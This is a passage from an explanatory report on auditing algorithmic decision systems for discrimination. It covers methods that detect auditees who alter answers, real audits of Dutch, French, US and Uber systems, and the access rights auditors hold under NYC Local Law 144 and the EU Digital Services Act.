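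A yes or no alone cannot show whose application produced it, because almost any applicant could have received the same answer. The first hidden layer consists of 32 numbers calculated directly from the application, and these should match the application the auditor submitted. Later layers have fewer numbers and have probably lost some of that detail. An auditor who knows from another source how the system answered the same application can compare the two answers instead.

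In a separate test on lies in the output of four large language models, most of the benefit of seeing inside the model came from the hidden layer nearest the output.

The classifiers in these experiments had only five inputs and artificial data, so the figures may not apply to a real benefits or hiring system. The charts also show the best of 64 runs for each combination of resources, so a typical run would be less accurate. The researchers estimated only the gap in average predictions and gave the auditor no outcomes, so the results do not extend to error rates.

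### Whether the auditor sees the real system

An auditee that recognises an audit may treat the auditor differently from ordinary users. Cen and Alur, comparing algorithms with human recruiters, describe the results of black-box audits as "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice", but this holds only if the auditor queries the same system as the public. Query access alone cannot establish that. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor whose only source of answers is controlled by the auditee cannot distinguish a fair system from an interface that only appears fair, however many queries the auditor sends.

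Even with white-box access, an auditor has to know that the model it inspected is the one in use. An auditor with a copy of the model can check this directly by rerunning past cases and comparing the results with the decisions people received. Without a copy, the auditor has to rely on other safeguards, each of which guarantees something narrower than Cen and Alur's claim.

### Random samples that the auditor draws

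If the auditee chooses which records to hand over, the auditor cannot tell how typical they are. An auditor who draws a random sample from the full list of cases can estimate the gap in that list, and the estimate will probably be within the margin of error. This assumes the list is complete, which it was not in the example of the deleted benefit claims. The auditor there might have noticed that the agency had sent more decision letters than there were cases on the list.

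Determining the outcome of each sampled case can be expensive, for example if an expert has to reassess every benefit claim. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, show how an auditor can leave most of this work to the auditee without trusting it. In the simplest version:

1. The auditor draws a random sample of cases.
2. The auditee assesses all of them and reports the results.
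3. The auditor reassesses a few, chosen at random, and rejects the report if any result is different.

Suppose the sample contains 2,000 claims and the auditor rechecks 60. If the auditee has misreported at least 5% of the claims, the chance that the auditor finds none of the false results is at most 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. If it has misreported fewer than 5%, the reported share of fraudulent claims is wrong by less than 5 percentage points.

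To rule out an error half as large, the auditor needs twice as many checks but four times as many cases in the sample. Couteau and colleagues prove that help from the auditee can reduce the number of cases the auditor has to assess but cannot prevent this growth in the sample.

Two honest reviewers may also disagree about a claim. Another version of the method allows for this, provided the error the auditor wants to rule out is more than twice the average disagreement. If reviewers disagree about 2% of claims, the auditor can rule out only errors of more than 4 points. Both versions assume that the auditor collects its cases after the developer finishes training the model and that the model does not change during the audit.

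### Comparison with ordinary users' results

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues recommend that auditors also collect answers from a source the auditee does not control, such as the results ordinary users received. If the auditor can match its queries exactly to users' cases, a single different answer shows that the two sources are inconsistent. Usually the match is imperfect, because the users' data may not include an attribute such as sex, and the auditor has to guess it from first names and will sometimes be wrong.

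The auditor then counts the mismatches and tests whether there are more than matching errors alone would produce. In the researchers' experiment on census income data, the guesses from names were right 94.2% of the time, so an honest auditee would produce about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons (127 × 5.8%). If 10% of the auditee's answers to the auditor differed from what users received, the auditor would expect about 19. In the experiment, an auditor who used 127 of 750 queries for comparisons detected altered answers 70% of the time.

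This method guarantees a certain probability of detection, but only if the auditor knows how often the matching goes wrong. That figure has to come from an independent source, such as a census. The researchers prove that the check no longer works if the auditee can influence the figure.

### Known-answer checks

An auditor can include some cases for which it already knows how the system should respond, perhaps because it submitted them earlier as an ordinary customer. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate the probability that k such checks expose altered answers as

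1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

where n is the number of queries, m is the number of altered answers and q is the chance that the auditee does not recognise a check as a check. If 5% of the answers are altered and q is 0.8, ten checks expose this 34% of the time and 50 checks 87% of the time. The auditor also has to be sure that the system has not changed since it learned the correct answers, because an ordinary update would look like an alteration.

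### Prior knowledge of the task

An auditor who doesn't know how the system treats ordinary users may still know what a competent system would do. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who has collected a private set of cases with their true outcomes. The company's real model should get most of these cases right, so too many errors suggest that the company is not giving the auditor that model's answers. This limits how large a gap the company can hide without being caught.

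In simulations, audits covered between 100 and 5,000 cases. For a model that detects whether the person in a photograph is smiling, the gap that could escape detection shrank to zero as the number of cases grew. For models that predict from census data whether someone has a job, part of the gap could still be hidden even in the largest audits.

The difference lies in how predictable the outcome is. The auditor has to tolerate as many errors as an unmanipulated model would make, so a harder task leaves more room for altered answers. This makes the check weak for many decision systems. The recidivism model that Zaccour and colleagues trained, for example, made wrong predictions for 32% of people.

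The method also assumes that the auditor's outcomes are correct and that an honest model would agree with them reasonably well. These outcomes must remain private too. The researchers prove that the check offers no protection if the auditee knows what the auditor knows, so a public dataset is unsuitable. Private outcomes are particularly hard to collect for people a lender refused.

### Hiding which answers the auditor examines

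Godinot and colleagues propose an oblivious audit, in which the auditee does not learn which of its answers the auditor reads:

1. The auditor and the auditee agree on a large set of candidate cases.
2. The auditee runs its system on all of them and fixes the answers by sending the auditor a digest, a short code calculated from the full list that does not reveal it.
3. The auditor chooses a random subset and looks up those answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides from the database's owner which entries someone is reading.
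4. The auditor calculates the gap between groups from the answers it retrieved.

The method guarantees that the auditee cannot adapt its answers to the auditor's selection or change them after sending the digest. The auditor learns no more answers than in an ordinary audit of the same size, which protects the auditee's model. Each lookup takes about a millisecond in a small database and 28 milliseconds in a 128-megabyte one.

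Godinot and colleagues combined this with known-answer checks and calculated how often an auditor would catch an auditee that was trying to conceal half of its gap. These are the results with 50 checks:

| Dataset and groups compared | Detection in an ordinary audit | Detection in an oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 20% | 36% |
| COMPAS, by gender | 44% | 68% |
| COMPAS, by race | 68% | 90% |
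| Hate speech, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The calculation assumes that the auditee wants to be fairly sure of passing. It therefore alters a larger share of its answers when it does not know which ones count. For race in the COMPAS data, that share rises from 2.8% to 5.6%, which explains most of the improvement. The improvement would be smaller against an auditee willing to take more risk of failing.

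Detection remained very unlikely in the hate speech data, where the gap was under 1 percentage point and the smaller group made up 8% of the cases. The method also depends on the candidate set, and both sides know which cases are in it. If those cases do not resemble the people the system serves, a fair result may not hold outside the set.

### Proofs about a secret model

Cryptography also allows an auditee to prove statements about a model without disclosing it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer whose model approves or denies claims. The insurer publishes a commitment, a code that reveals nothing about the model but ties the insurer to it. It then gives the auditor a zero-knowledge proof, which could show that the committed model reaches a certain accuracy on the auditor's cases without revealing anything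 else. Later, the insurer can prove to each customer that the same model decided their claim.

Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable because they verify a model only on a fixed set of cases. The researchers therefore recommend test data that are independent of the model and its training data.

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) extends the proof to the decisions that real customers receive. Each customer gives the auditor a commitment to the details they submitted, so the company cannot change its records of those details before the audit. The company then proves that the gap between groups of these customers is within an agreed limit, and that a random sample of the answers came from the committed model. The number of answers to verify does not keep growing with the number of customers.

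The method adds little delay for customers, who wait about 0.23 seconds for an answer. The audit averages 0.005 seconds per query for a logistic regression and 9.7 seconds for a neural network with 42.5 million parameters. FairProof, an earlier method that proves a different kind of fairness, took almost four minutes per query for a network with only 130 parameters.

Such a proof guarantees that the company calculated the result correctly with the model it committed to, without showing the auditor the model or the customers' details. It assumes that the customers are real and that their recorded details, including each person's group, are accurate. If race is missing or wrong in the company's records, the proof will still be valid, but the gap it certifies may be wrong. A proof about error rates would also need verified outcomes.

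*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, describes ZkAudit, a method that lets auditors ask new questions later. The developer commits to the training data and the model, and auditors can then request a calculation of their choice on either and receive a proof that the result is correct. This gives them some of the benefits of white-box access, but they still have to know what to ask. Someone reading the model or its data directly might notice a problem nobody had suspected.

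Zero-knowledge proofs still require too much computing power for language models with tens of billions of parameters, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). An alternative is secure hardware, an isolated part of a processor that can certify which model it ran and that nobody changed the results. The auditor then has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

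## What access have auditors obtained in practice, and what did it let them show?

Researchers have so far tried oblivious audits and cryptographic proofs mainly in experiments. Auditors of real systems have relied on legal powers, information requests, court orders and the people the systems scored.

| System | What the auditors held | How they got it |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefit checks | A record for every recipient in two years, with nationality and the checks each person faced | A demand from the national human rights institute |
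| Dutch student grant checks | Totals by migration background | The agency commissioned the audit, and the national statistics office linked the data |
| French family benefits score | The scoring formula, but no claimants' records | Information requests |
| Rotterdam welfare fraud model | The model and the records that trained it | Information requests |
| COMPAS | Scores and later arrests | A public records request |
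| US immigration detention score | Individual records with scores | Court orders |
| Uber drivers' pay | Trip and payment records of 258 drivers | The drivers' own data access requests |
| Amsterdam welfare fraud model | Several versions of the model and results from a live trial | The city's cooperation |

### Childcare benefit records on the tax authority's laptops

For years, the Dutch tax authority made some parents repay large sums of childcare benefit over small mistakes. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 called this an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned. Several dozen parents then complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) that the authority had also targeted them because of their foreign origin. The Institute demanded data from the authority and published its analysis as *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende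 effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022).

The Institute had a record for each of the 527,838 people who received the benefit in 2014 and the 664,036 who received it in 2018, and compared them by descent. It counted people as being of foreign descent if they had a foreign nationality, alone or alongside a Dutch one, or had immigrated since 1989. Zaccour and colleagues mistakenly cite this as an audit that used only confusion matrices and compared men with women.

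Data protection rules kept the records inside the tax authority's computer systems, according to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. The Institute's staff analysed them on site, on laptops the authority provided. The first and second files each took about five months to get. The authority's staff compiled the data and checked the Institute's code for errors, but they did not see its conclusions before publication.

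These are some of the results for 2014:

| What happened to the parent | Foreign descent | Dutch descent | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four kinds of check | 21.38% | 11.03% | 2.19 |
| Selection by the risk classification model | 2.69% | 0.33% | 8.39 |
| A label of "intent or gross negligence" | 3.25% | 0.48% | 6.99 |
| An entry on the fraud blacklist, at any time | 7.82% | 1.59% | 5.25 |

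An odds ratio divides one group's odds (the number selected ÷ the number not selected) by the other group's odds. The Institute takes the 2.19 to mean that the authority checked parents of foreign descent 2.19 times as often, but the ratio of the two percentages is only 1.94. The two measures are almost the same for rare events, such as selection by the risk model.

With individual records, the Institute could test other explanations. The gap persisted among both men and women, among parents with different numbers of children, and within each type of childcare. Among parents who used childminders, the authority checked 19.2% of those of foreign descent and 7.9% of those of Dutch descent. The file did not contain income or the size of the benefit, and one kind of check targeted large benefits, so part of the gap could reflect differences in what parents claimed.

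The Institute also had no record of which claims were wrong, so it could not calculate error rates for the checks. There is indirect evidence of errors in applying the "intent or gross negligence" label, which denied parents a repayment plan based on what they could afford. The Institute cites a later sample in which about 94% of these labels were unjustified. If that share also applied in 2014, unjustified labels were about six times as common among parents of foreign descent, even if every justified label belonged to that group. However, the Institute had to identify the labels by searching officials' free-text notes, so it may have missed some and counted others by mistake.

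The Institute did not investigate what caused the gaps, because European case law did not require that at this stage. Complainants can establish a presumption of indirect discrimination by showing that a rule affects a considerably larger share of one group, or that a smaller difference persists over a long period. The tax authority must then prove, in each complaint, that factors unrelated to descent explain the difference or that its approach was justified.

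No court has set a number for "considerably larger". The Institute argued that its smallest odds ratio for the more targeted checks, 3.52, was large enough. At that ratio, if the two groups were the same size, about 78 of every 100 people selected would be of foreign descent. Its argument is weaker for the most common kind of check, where the gap was 6.2 percentage points in 2014 and 3.4 in 2018. The Institute called this a persistent difference, but it had data for only those two years, and the gap almost halved between them.

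The Dutch government responded in a letter to parliament in November 2022 (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2022). The debate has since widened beyond this benefit. In May 2026 a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times (*recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*).

### Student grants and the statistics office

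DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, pays a grant to students who live away from their parents. It used a risk profile and staff judgement to decide which students' living arrangements to check. Journalists questioned the process in June 2023 after contacting 70 lawyers, 32 of whom shared information. Those 32 lawyers had defended students in 376 cases, and 367 of those students had a migrant background, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023).

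The 98% figure describes students who went to court with the help of these lawyers, not everyone DUO checked, so it could partly reflect who chose to appeal. Still, Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that the education minister immediately stopped the use of risk profiles and told DUO to check students at random.

Two audits followed, one by the accounting firm PwC for the minister and one by the non-profit Algorithm Audit for DUO. DUO does not record students' origins, so the early evidence relied on surnames and estimates. The government apologised on the basis of PwC's report, before it had official figures.

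The national statistics office, Statistics Netherlands, then filled the gap. As described in Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*, the process had three steps:

1. DUO gave the statistics office students' citizen numbers, education, age and distance from their parents, along with their risk category and the results of any check or appeal.
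2. The statistics office added each student's country of birth and origin.
3. It gave DUO and Algorithm Audit only totals, covering more than 300,000 students between 2014 and 2022.

The auditors saw no individual records, but an organisation with no stake in the result had calculated the totals from individually linked data. The auditors still had to trust DUO's records of its own checks.

The new figures showed a slightly larger disparity than the surnames had. The risk profile gave higher scores to vocational students and to those who lived closer to their parents, and students with a non-European background were overrepresented in both groups. Staff added to the disparity when they chose whom to check. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that inspectors visited students of non-European descent more often even when the profile rated them low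 risk. Algorithm Audit found no bias in the appeal procedure itself, although students with a migration background made up a high share of those who appealed.

Algorithm Audit also found that DUO had detected more improper grants among students with a non-European background, and it attributes this mainly to the extra checks. The totals cannot fully confirm that explanation, because nobody knows how many unchecked students in each group had broken the rules.

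In October 2024 a Dutch court ruled that evidence is invalid if it comes from a control process that indirectly discriminates. The following month, the minister announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students. Totals were enough here because the issue was whom DUO had checked, not how accurate the checks were. The government had also accepted the finding before the official figures arrived, so the auditors did not have to defend those figures against an opponent with better data.

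### Models without representative cases

CNAF, the French family benefits fund, gives each claimant a risk score to help decide whose files to check. In 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net audited the score using a formula for it, without query access or real claimants' records. Zaccour and colleagues describe how the group rebuilt the model and tested it on invented typical claimants. The group reported that low income, unemployment and living in a disadvantaged area all raised the score.

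Without real records, the formula could not show how many disabled people or single mothers exceed the threshold for a check, or how many of the people it flags have made a mistake in their claims.

CNAF had refused to release the code it was using. In a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the government argued that dishonest claimants could use such details to evade checks. It added that CNAF gives people the data it holds on them if they ask.

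In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to overturn CNAF's refusal to abandon the score. Ten more had joined by January 2026, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026).

On 15 January 2026, CNAF published the source code of the model it had started using that month. This did not settle the dispute, because the plaintiffs were challenging CNAF's refusal in September 2024 to abandon the score, when it was using a model from 2018. La Quadrature du Net (2026) requested the older model on 28 January and told the court in February that it had not received a reply. The plaintiffs could therefore examine the new model in detail, but not the older one.

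Their evidence on the older model came from CNAF. They obtained an internal 2025 study that covers both versions and, according to La Quadrature du Net, acknowledges discriminatory effects. They submitted it to the court in December 2025. CNAF's ethics working group had also discussed the legal risk. According to its notes (CNAF, 2025), a debate about replacing targeted checks with random ones would be hard to avoid. The court closed the written phase at the end of January 2026, and La Quadrature du Net expected a public hearing that spring.

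Journalists obtained more from Rotterdam, which had used a model until 2021 to choose welfare recipients for fraud checks. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and the magazine WIRED had the model itself and training records on 12,707 people, so they could alter one characteristic at a time and see how the score changed. They reported in 2023 that being a woman or speaking poor Dutch, among other things, could raise a person's score.

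These records were more informative than invented profiles, but they described people the city had already investigated. Those people may differ from welfare recipients in general, so a gap between groups in the training data may not match the gap among everyone the model scored. The city had stopped using the model by the time the investigation appeared, so the findings could inform debate about such systems but came too late to help people who had already undergone checks.

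### COMPAS and the limits of better records

ProPublica had what the French and Rotterdam audits lacked, which was real scores linked to later arrests. Its reporters obtained scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them with criminal records from the following two years. These were the main results, with a medium or high score counted as a flag:

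| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the false positive rates, while the developer, Northpointe, emphasised the similar precision. Some academics also rejected the finding of bias. Zaccour and colleagues argue that poor access largely causes such disputes and that better access could prevent them. But both sides accepted the same records in their main disagreement, and the two measures conflict mathematically.

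The false positive rate depends on the other three numbers. Suppose a share p of a group reoffends:

1. The system correctly flags a share p × TPR of the group.
2. If its precision is q, every correct flag comes with (1 − q)/q wrong ones. Wrong flags therefore make up p × TPR × (1 − q)/q of the group.
3. Dividing this by 1 − p, the share who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − q) ÷ q] × TPR

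If precision and the true positive rate were both 60% for both groups, the false positive rate would still be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants, because their re-arrest rates differ. Whenever re-arrest rates differ between groups, an imperfect score cannot equalise all three measures. More records would give more precise estimates of the two false positive rates, but would not determine which measure a court should care about.

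The re-arrest rates also depend partly on police behaviour, so better data on actual offences could change the figures in the table in favour of either side.

Critics also suspect that ProPublica's file lacked some of the inputs COMPAS uses, which Zaccour and colleagues say may have altered the measured gaps. Missing inputs would not have changed the error rates above, because ProPublica had the scores defendants received and did not have to run incomplete records through the model.

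ProPublica also used a regression to compare defendants with similar criminal histories, ages and later arrests, and reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than White defendants to receive a higher score. But ProPublica didn't have all of COMPAS's inputs. If COMPAS used other information that differed between the groups, the regression would attribute some of that information's influence to race. An auditor with all the inputs could check whether this happened.

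In July 2016, two months after ProPublica's article, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS at sentencing but required that they receive written warnings about its limits. One warning is that some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as high risk. The court could require this warning without resolving the dispute over which measure of fairness was correct.

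Robert Koulish and Kate Evans used similar records in their 2021 audit of a score that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses to help decide whom to detain. They obtained the records through court orders and, according to Zaccour and colleagues, could compare results for people with different social vulnerabilities. Selective labels limit an audit of this kind, because auditors can observe whether someone misses a court hearing only if that person is not in detention.

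### What 258 Uber drivers' records revealed

People affected by a system can sometimes request their own records and pool them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) studied Uber this way with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps drivers use their right of access under data protection law. The organisation requested data on behalf of 258 British drivers and received 40 to 45 files for a typical driver. Together, the files covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers removed names and other direct identifiers before analysing the data.

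The drivers helped choose the questions, which were about changes over time rather than gaps between groups. Uber had begun introducing "dynamic pricing" in Britain in February 2023. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary separately, so Uber's share of the fare changes from trip to trip.

| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
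| Pay per hour, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation and compare the year before the change with the year after. They do not deduct drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance.

Uber had said that its share of fares remained stable, and the mean supports this. But trip records show that the share exceeded 50% on some trips, while on others Uber paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Uber usually took a larger share of expensive fares. The weekly average that the company has begun to show drivers hides this pattern.

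Individual records also let the researchers compare the same drivers' pay before and after the change. Of the 114 drivers with data for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Their average hourly pay, including waiting time, fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The paper describes this as a larger fall than among all drivers, but £1.45 is less than the £3.14 drop in the table. Different treatment of inflation might explain the conflict.

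Drivers chose to take part, and those with complaints about Uber may have been more likely to do so. Binns and colleagues compared their sample with other sources and found a similar proportion of men, but 58% of their drivers were under 40, compared with 32% of all private hire drivers in London. Following the same drivers over time removes some differences between participants and non-participants, but the results would still be biased if people joined because their own pay had fallen.

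Uber's files had no common trip number, so the researchers matched trips to payments by time. From February 2022 until dynamic pricing began a year later, the field for the passenger's fare contained something else, so the comparison of Uber's share leaves out that year. Demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed, and the researchers do not claim that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay.

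Their evidence that pay became less predictable is weaker than their evidence on Uber's share. A model trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay very poorly, which they attribute to dynamic pricing. But their model trained on 2019 trips explained 83% of the variation in pay in 2024, long after dynamic pricing had arrived. The 2022 data may have been unusual, perhaps because of the same changes to Uber's files that affected the fares.

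Drivers obtained a much larger legal result without measuring a disparity. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, working with its French counterpart, fined Uber €825 million for making automated decisions about individual drivers, according to CNIL's *Décisions automatisées*. The case began in 2020 with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, partly about the automatic suspension of their accounts. To establish a breach of this kind, a regulator has to find out how the company makes decisions, but doesn't have to estimate how much drivers' pay has changed.

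### Amsterdam's live trial

Amsterdam gave outsiders unusually close access to Smart Check, a model meant to identify welfare applications that needed further investigation. The city gave Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw several versions of the model, along with data on how it performed with real applicants. They published their investigation in June 2025.

Early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. Developers reweighted the training cases, and the gap largely disappeared in new tests. But when the city tried it on incoming applications in 2023, the corrected model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, reversing the earlier disparity by nationality.

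The earlier tests could not have ruled this out because, like the Rotterdam records, they covered past cases that staff had chosen to investigate. Chance could also have contributed to the gap in the trial, but the city did not need to resolve this to make its decision, because the model also performed no better than its caseworkers. The city ended the pilot in November 2023.

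## What do the law and privacy protection allow auditors to see?

Amsterdam chose to let journalists examine its model. When an organisation refuses access, an auditor needs a legal right to the data, and most of these rights belong to regulators or to auditors the organisation has hired.

| Law | Regulators | Hired auditors | Independent researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Published audits, and whatever they obtain in an investigation | Whatever records the employer or vendor provides | Published totals |
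| EU Digital Services Act | Data they need to check compliance | Data relevant to a yearly audit | Public data from the largest platforms, and non-public data after vetting |
| EU AI Act | Documentation and development data for high-risk systems, and source code as a last resort | The same development data, for the few systems that need outside certification | Brief entries in a public register |
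| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Any personal data they need for an investigation | No right of their own | No right of their own, but people can request their records and pass them on |

### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* prohibits employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The auditor must test for disparate impact by sex, race and ethnicity, but the audit may cover more.

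The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the minimum calculations. If a tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it scores them, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor then uses the applicable rate to calculate impact ratios separately for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

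The scoring rate can hide a gap among the people an employer considers. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply, and 50 in each group score above the median. The rule requires only the impact ratio for these scores, which is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 14 from A and 6 from B, the ratio for interviews is 0.43.

The rule also does not require a margin of error. In one of the city's worked examples, an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women depends on just 12 people.

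Auditors can combine data from several employers. An employer may rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. According to the department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the employers do not have to be hiring for the same type of job. A pooled audit can therefore miss the kind of job-by-job disparities that Bommasani and colleagues found at pymetrics.

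The guidance also forbids auditors to guess applicants' race or sex, for example from their names. This avoids the errors that proxies cause, but auditors have to leave out everyone who did not state their race or sex. They must report how many people they left out, but they do not have to report how many of those people the tool selected.

### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several, far more people had missing data than complete data.

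To show how much this could matter, they calculated the highest and lowest impact ratios each group could have. Suppose a tool selected 180 of 400 Black applicants, or 45%, and 50% of the most selected group. The impact ratio is 0.90. Another 100 applicants did not state their race. If all of them are Black, the selection rate for Black applicants is between

180 ÷ 500 = 36% and 280 ÷ 500 = 56%,

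depending on how many of the 100 the tool selected. With the other group's rate unchanged, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.72 to 1.12.

In the published audits that gave the necessary numbers, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if the missing applicants all belonged to a single group. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%.

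These ranges would be narrower if the auditor also published how many applicants of unknown race the tool selected. If the tool had selected 45 of the 100 in the example, the lowest possible rate would be 180 ÷ 455 and the highest 225 ÷ 445, and the impact ratio would be between 0.79 and 1.01.

About 16% of the reports used test data, which the auditor or vendor can make up. In some, the auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results don't show how the tool treats anyone. In another report, every group had an identical selection rate.

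In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, though chance may explain some of these because many of the groups were small. The share with a ratio above 1 was 54%, and such a ratio is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule requires. Gerchick and colleagues also mention an auditor that passes or fails tools, and they found no published audit in which it failed one.

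According to the department's guidance, Local Law 144 does not require employers to change or stop using a tool, whatever the audit finds, including a low ratio. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, but a different city agency handles discrimination complaints.

### Compliance and enforcement

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), found 13 different audit reports. Neither figure shows how many employers break the law, because employers decide whether it applies to them. The city's rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that believes its recruiters give more weight to something else can conclude that it needs no audit. An outsider cannot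 check that conclusion from the company's website.

The city did little to check it either. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, that called the first two years of enforcement ineffective. The department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

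The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing for companies, reports that the department has also gained a new commissioner, more staff and a research and analytics division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. Better enforcement could lead to more audits with fewer mistakes, but it would not give researchers the records behind the totals, because the law does not require employers to share them.

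### Researchers' rights under the Digital Services Act

Of the four laws, the EU's Digital Services Act gives independent researchers the strongest rights. It covers only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU, so researchers can't use it to audit a benefits agency or an ordinary employer. But large platforms also make decisions about people, such as who sees a job advertisement.

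Article 40 of the Act offers researchers two routes:

- **Public data**, such as posts and likes on public profiles. Non-commercial researchers apply to the platform and do not have to work for a university.
- **Non-public data**, such as individual users' behaviour and internal documents. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, study a "systemic risk" in the EU and show that they can protect the data.

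Systemic risks include harm to fundamental rights, such as discrimination. Researchers who want non-public data apply to a national regulator, which vets them and sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to object, for example because the data contain trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to provide access. This route opened only in October 2025, after the Commission adopted a delegated act, a set of detailed rules that supplements a law. Most newsrooms cannot apply because they are not research organisations.

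Platforms themselves decide on researchers' applications for public data. *In Critical Condition* (Scott and Seiling, 2025) reports that Meta's application form has 53 questions and that most platforms decide within one or two months, though some have taken more than 200 days. Some platforms also require researchers to accept restrictive terms. YouTube, for example, prohibits them from using the data to learn about its usage or revenue.

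### What Meta's and TikTok's research interfaces leave out

Approved researchers may still receive incomplete data. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) compared what users see with what researchers can retrieve. They set up two accounts with no real person behind them, one on Instagram during the 2024 US election campaign and one on TikTok during the 2025 German campaign. They recorded more than 4,000 posts recommended to these accounts, along with all the data the platforms sent to the browser. They then looked for the same posts through the official research interfaces.

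| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Share of posts that researchers could retrieve | About 75% | About 50% |
| Share of data fields available for a post | 17% | 42% |
| Request limit | 1,000 a day | 1,000 a week |

The Instagram figure in the first row is out of date. For much of the study, Meta gave researchers full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which excluded 49% of the posts the test account had seen. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. The current threshold would exclude about 2.5% of the posts.

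On TikTok, many of the missing posts may have disappeared before the researchers looked for them. By 4 March 2025, about a week after the test account stopped collecting, 23% of the posts were no longer online. Only 54% of the political posts were still available, compared with 79% of the others. An auditor who used only the surviving posts would have the same problem as the auditor of the benefits agency that had deleted withdrawn claims, because the missing cases differ from the rest.

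The figures for data fields are rougher. The Instagram figure comes from a single post, and the TikTok figure from an earlier comparison in 2023. Many of the missing fields may be unimportant, but some appear, from their names, to record whether the platform had added a warning to a post or limited its spread. Without those fields, an auditor cannot tell whether the platform intervened more often against some groups than others.

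The rules on combining data are a more serious obstacle to measuring disparities. TikTok prohibits researchers from linking its data to outside information about a user or device, and Meta forbids linking its data to other data without its written permission. An auditor who wants to know whether a platform promotes Black and White creators equally has to get each creator's race from another source and add it to the platform's data, which these terms can prevent.

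The European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for giving researchers inadequate access, and preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also breached their duties. Bekavac and Mayer want the EU to let researchers collect public data independently, so that they can check what the platforms provide.

### Regulators' access under the AI Act

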